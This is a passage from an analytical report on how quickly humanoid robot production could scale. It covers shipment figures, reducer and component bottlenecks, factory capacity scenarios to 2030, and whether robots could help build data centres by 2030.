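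Growth in humanoid shipments has slowed only somewhat in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 55,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, a doubling time of just under seven months. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

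Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (WAM, 2026, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*), while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry committee claimed over 40,000 for China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*), but it may define humanoids more broadly. The three research firms agree fairly well, so their figures are the safer guide.

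Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid shipments of 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030. That implies a doubling time of about 16 months, much slower than the recent trend. A group of 23 forecasters on the website Metaculus was more optimistic. They estimated that buyers would get about 3.5 million humanoids for household work alone before 2031 (*How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024). Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies only about 1.1 million by then for all uses.

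Tesla has by far the largest plans. It stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and announced in October that the line replacing them had begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus (Infobae, 2026, *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus*). Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year and hopes eventually to make 10 million a year at a second factory in Texas (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*). Most of the Fremont equipment is in place. But Elon Musk, Tesla's CEO, says reaching the full rate of 20,000 a week will take at least a year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robots it has made. Its quarterly results left the entry for Optimus capacity blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

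Chinese companies are well ahead in actual output. AgiBot, the largest, built its 20,000th robot in September, and China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The American company Figure says it went from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At that rate, it would build about 8,800 a year if it ran day and night, but it had delivered just over 350 robots of that model when it made the claim.

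### The shortage of gearboxes

Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each robot component with the number that one humanoid needs, and found that reducers would run out first. A reducer is a precision gearbox that converts an electric motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

| Reducer | Typical use | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
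|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other joints that bear weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The scarcest input limits production, as in the section on economic theory, and here the limit is 500,000 humanoids a year. If planetary and cycloidal reducers both became plentiful, strain wave reducers would limit production to a million a year. The next limits would be torque sensors and the encoders that measure a joint's position, both at 1.25 million, then the screws that turn rotation into straight movement at 1.5 million, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring aren't a concern. For example, a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

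The 500,000 limit assumes that humanoid makers get every planetary reducer, but other machines need them too. The 55,000 humanoids of 2026 use about 330,000 reducers, at six per robot, or 11% of supply. If other customers' purchases stayed constant, building ten times as many humanoids would require suppliers to double their output, and building a hundred times as many would require 12 times today's output.

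More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière based their calculation on a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands, but they put the current Optimus at roughly 50 actuators per hand. (An actuator is the motor and gearing that moves one joint.) They estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. The robot in the table has 22, so tripling would add 44. If these were all strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that type instead of 12, and present output would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids a year. The limit could be even lower, because finger reducers are much smaller than those for other joints and existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

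Complete hands are also scarce. AgiLink, a leading maker that AgiBot spun off, has produced just over 15,000, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots. Many jobs don't need a complete hand, though. Warehouse work rarely requires every finger, and good software has let robots with simple grippers do quite precise tasks.

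Suppliers can expand reducer production much faster than ASML can expand production of EUV tools. Reducers need micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese companies have also entered a business that Japanese firms used to dominate, and they accept lower profits. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand for robots suddenly soared, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. A 30-fold rise would require output to grow about 2.3-fold a year for four years, which is within the range that American factories reached in the Second World War.

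Materials could limit production even if there were enough factories. Motors need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on Chinese magnet exports among Tesla's unsolved problems. An American company that built its own reducer factory might still have to wait for Beijing to approve magnet exports.

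### Factories, builders and staff

Denain and Rivière estimated the factory space for 10 million humanoids a year from RoboFab, a factory owned by the American robot maker Agility. The calculation has four steps:

1. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility wants it to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Assuming it reaches 60% of that, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot.
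2. At that density, 10 million humanoids need about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.
3. A Tesla factory takes about 2,000 people to build, so 20 of them would take 40,000.
4. Battery factories employ about as many people as it took to build them, and car factories two to three times as many. The 20 robot factories would therefore employ 40,000 to 120,000.

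The first step is the weakest, because RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at most 5% of its target. The staffing estimate also looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the 20 factories would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect large factories to be more efficient. But with 120,000 staff, each worker would have to make 83 humanoids a year, compared with 12 at RoboFab even if it reached the assumed 6,000 a year. These figures exclude the people who make the parts.

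Still, workers would probably be easier to find for the factories than for data centres. Building the factories would take about a tenth of the workforce needed to build 25 GW of data centres a year. Most factory jobs wouldn't require an apprenticeship, so new staff could train during construction.

Construction time depends on the country. In China, a well-funded developer could open a robot factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting a car factory is faster. Ford changed a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla took less than six months to go from the last cars to the first Optimus robots in Fremont, including 46 days to remove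 the old equipment. Reaching full output takes at least another year, so most of the delay comes after the factory opens.

Musk told investors that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made before, according to a transcript from AllMind. He has said that a new car can use wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but almost everything in Optimus is new, so Tesla has had to find new suppliers or make the parts itself. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, 易 reports, and Musk expects the slowest supplier to determine how many robots Tesla can finish.

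### If robots became useful by the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combined these limits in a scenario for the end of 2030. They assume that at the end of 2027 robots become able to do most of the manual tasks that people do, and that buyers then want almost unlimited numbers. At that point, humanoid factories would be making about 200,000 a year. This is consistent with the present pace, since third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring that to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

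Three years of growth at the rates seen in past demand shocks would bring production to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The paper's final estimate is lower, because it takes time to build new factories and obtain reducers, and manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

| Type | Clearly achievable per year | Plausible with rapid expansion | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
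| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These are rates of production at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would be made during that year. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusual luck with reducers, and probably simple hands. The humanoid row matters most for Aschenbrenner's claim because drones can't install transformers, even though factories make far more of them.

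The scenario also assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. Denain and Rivière left out superintelligent planning and robots that help build robots, which would speed up the expansion once enough capable robots existed. Their estimate is therefore a useful starting point for the growth models in the section on economic theory. A population of a few million robots that doubled every year would reach 100 million in about five years.

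But nobody knows whether robots will be widely useful by the end of 2027, and manufacturers' schedules suggest it will take longer. Tesla plans only its first deliveries to other companies around then. Robert Playter, chief executive of Hyundai-owned Boston Dynamics, said at a panel discussion summarised by McKinsey that the company expects more advanced pilots in 2027 and factory use around 2028. If the demand shock came two years later, the figures in the table would apply to the end of 2032, or perhaps a little earlier because the industry would be larger when the shock came.

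### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd gives a far higher estimate. He argues that the world could make about a billion humanoids a year within five years if car factories switched to making them. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate for a world where robots can truly replace human workers, and he says reaching that rate could take much longer.

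He bases his estimate of robot prices on solar panels, which became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. A humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks the price might eventually reach $1,000, or $2,000 if precise hands stay expensive. A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would double that, and electricity would add 3 cents. Running the AI could at first cost up to $10 an hour, but he expects that to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve.

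Prices are already well below Todd's starting point. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 works out to about $30,000 per robot shipped. The consultancy Roland Berger (2026) projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000 and about $2 an hour to run. That hourly cost is several times Todd's figure but still far below wages in rich countries. His weakest cost assumption is that a robot lasts three years. According to Lambert, Musk said Tesla still has to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. A $10,000 robot that lasted a month would cost about $14 an hour before repairs.

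Todd bases his estimate of a billion robots a year on the total weight of cars produced. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. At 80 kg per robot, the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes factories could convert only half their capacity, which leaves about 840 million, and he rounds this to a billion.

Based on Denain and Rivière's figures for output per unit of floor space, the factories that make 90 million cars would have room to make about 81 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. Tesla's plans are closer to Todd's ratio, because it hopes to make a million robots a year in a space where it used to make far fewer cars. Neither RoboFab nor Fremont has come close to its planned output, so it is too early to tell which ratio is right.

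Components are a more serious problem. If each humanoid uses six planetary reducers, building 840 million humanoids a year would take 5 billion reducers, about 1,700 times present output. Suppliers would have to increase output 4.4-fold every year for five years. American tank and synthetic rubber production grew that fast during the Second World War, but for a shorter time. Todd recognises that some component might become the bottleneck and asks readers with manufacturing experience for help.

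One reader replied that parts and logistics usually limit a factory more than the building does. Car factories depend on whole regions of suppliers, which have their own layers of suppliers. The reader also argued that robots need far more precision than cars, that workers would have to calibrate each one, and that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The point about suppliers fits the reducer figures and Tesla's experience. The 20-year estimate looks too pessimistic, because the reader described such machines as built by hand, but companies now ship over 16,000 humanoids a quarter.

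Car suppliers can help more than the reader implies. Bosch and Schaeffler, two large German suppliers, have agreed to work with a company called Humanoid on scaling up production (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid partners with Bosch, Schaeffler to scale robot production*). Tesla has approved three Chinese parts makers for mass production of Optimus components. But people will still want cars, so only some car-making capacity would switch to robots. If a tenth did, Todd's method would give about 84 million robots a year and the floor-space method about 8 million.

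Todd's slower alternative is to build new factories. He calculates that if output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Starting from 55,000 in 2026, it would take about 14 years, or eight if the industry could sustain its 2025–26 growth rate. He guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Making a billion robots a year by 2031 would therefore require having useful robots almost immediately, converting most of the car industry and expanding reducer production enormously. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5 to 10 million is easier to defend, because they checked it against individual components.

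### What holds back use today

The evidence that robots are doing useful work has improved in 2026, but it is still thin. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to WAM. But Counterpoint finds that nearly all the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, according to ITHome. AgiBot, for example, expects to have about 1,000 robots at one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint says manufacturing and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth likely in the first half of 2027.

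Some factories have moved past demonstrations:

- A Figure robot or robots worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Fourier Lacks Industrial-Scale References*. That is about 390 parts per working day. A person who loaded one every 30 seconds would finish in a little over three hours.
- BMW Group calls the Spartanburg trial a success and is now using another robot, AEON, in Leipzig to carry materials to the line.
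- Renault is deploying 350 humanoids at its electric-car factory in Douai, France, as Dnistran, in *Forget Tesla’s Optimus*, reports.
- The Chinese maker UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its industrial Walker S robots in 2026, mainly to car and electronics manufacturers.

These cases show that a humanoid can do a repetitive factory job for months, but not how often people had to step in or whether the robot cost less than a worker. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* argues that we now need evidence on whether customers renew, how many hours the robots work, and how much supervision and maintenance they need. Manufacturers publish very little of this.

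Reliability is the most common complaint. According to McKinsey's summary, Mikell Taylor, who directs robotics strategy at General Motors, told the panel that car factories need predictable machines and that much of the newer AI in robots is far from ready for them. One stopped robot can hold up everyone further down an assembly line. Reliability is also a mechanical problem. The fingers of Tesla's robots, for example, must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and unlike skin, they can't heal.

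Robots also lack training data. Tesla collects recordings from millions of people driving its cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Robots made in the first several months will mostly produce training data for later ones and do little paid work.

Safety rules are especially hard for legged robots to meet. The usual way to make an industrial machine safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and could land on someone. Fences protect people but remove much of the advantage of a robot that can work where people do. Wheels partly solve the problem, and AEON has them on its legs. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind told the same panel that AI in a physical machine raises questions of safety, standards and accountability that a chatbot doesn't.

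Batteries limit how long a robot can work each day. Todd puts the average power use of Optimus at 0.3 kW, so an eight-hour shift takes 2.4 kWh. Good lithium cells store about 0.25 kWh per kilogram, so the robot would have to carry about 10 kg of them, or more for heavy lifting. That is manageable in a factory, where the robot can change batteries or plug in between tasks. It is harder to manage on a half-built site without a reliable power supply, and in neither place can a robot work all 24 hours.

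Even a robot that works well will spread gradually. Playter says companies often need two to three years to get used to robots in their buildings before they want more, and that forecasts of exponential growth rarely allow for this: "People's attitudes don't scale as fast as the tech." At that pace, a company that received its first humanoids at the end of 2027 would decide in 2030 whether to order thousands more. The delay might be shorter if the robots were very good and labour very scarce, since competitors would be under pressure to follow early adopters.

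### Could robots build the data centres?

The table converts production rates into total numbers of robots so that they can be compared with a workforce. It assumes that output grows at a steady rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, and adds about 200,000 robots made before then. It counts every humanoid, including those that have worn out or can't do construction work. Robots would have to join the work by about mid-2029 to make much difference to a cluster due in August 2030.

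| Output rate at the end of 2030 | Total made by mid-2029 | Total made by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million a year | 0.7 million | 2.1 million |
| 3 million a year | 0.8 million | 3.3 million |
| 10 million a year | 1.1 million | 7.7 million |

Even on the fastest path, the number of humanoids made worldwide by the end of 2030 would only just match the number of people who work in American construction, roughly eight million. Building 25 GW of data centres a year takes far fewer people, 330,000 to 420,000. If each robot could work two shifts a day at a human pace, about 200,000 robots could replace them all. That is between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the robots that would be made by mid-2029.

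So there could be enough robots, if they were good enough at the work and data-centre owners could outbid other buyers. The owners have the money, since 200,000 robots at $30,000 each would cost $6 billion, much less than the $50 billion price of a single gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The robots' ability is the greater problem. Tesla expects to start with dangerous and repetitive factory jobs, which are much easier to learn than work on a building site that changes every day. Electricians need the kind of dexterity that robot makers find hardest to achieve, and the law reserves some of their work for qualified people. Early robots are more likely to carry materials and pull cable, which would let each electrician get more done.

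Robots would help even less with the other bottlenecks by 2030. A large transformer for a site that opens in August 2030 should already be on order. Robots might help wind transformer coils in 2029, but the extra transformers would reach sites only after the deadline. The same applies to turbines. General-purpose robots are unlikely to replace the specialists at ASML's suppliers early on, and they would not speed up permits or grid studies.

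A robot boom would also compete with data centres for chips, memory and electricity. Ten million humanoids working constantly at 0.3 kW each would draw 3 GW, not counting the power for any AI they used in data centres. Their factories would need transformers and electricians too, although most would probably be in China.

At 10 million a year, factories would make more humanoids in 2031 than there are construction workers in the United States. If customers had found by 2030 that the robots could be trusted with the work, robots could help build new turbine and transformer factories early enough for those factories to help supply a cluster due in 2033 or later.
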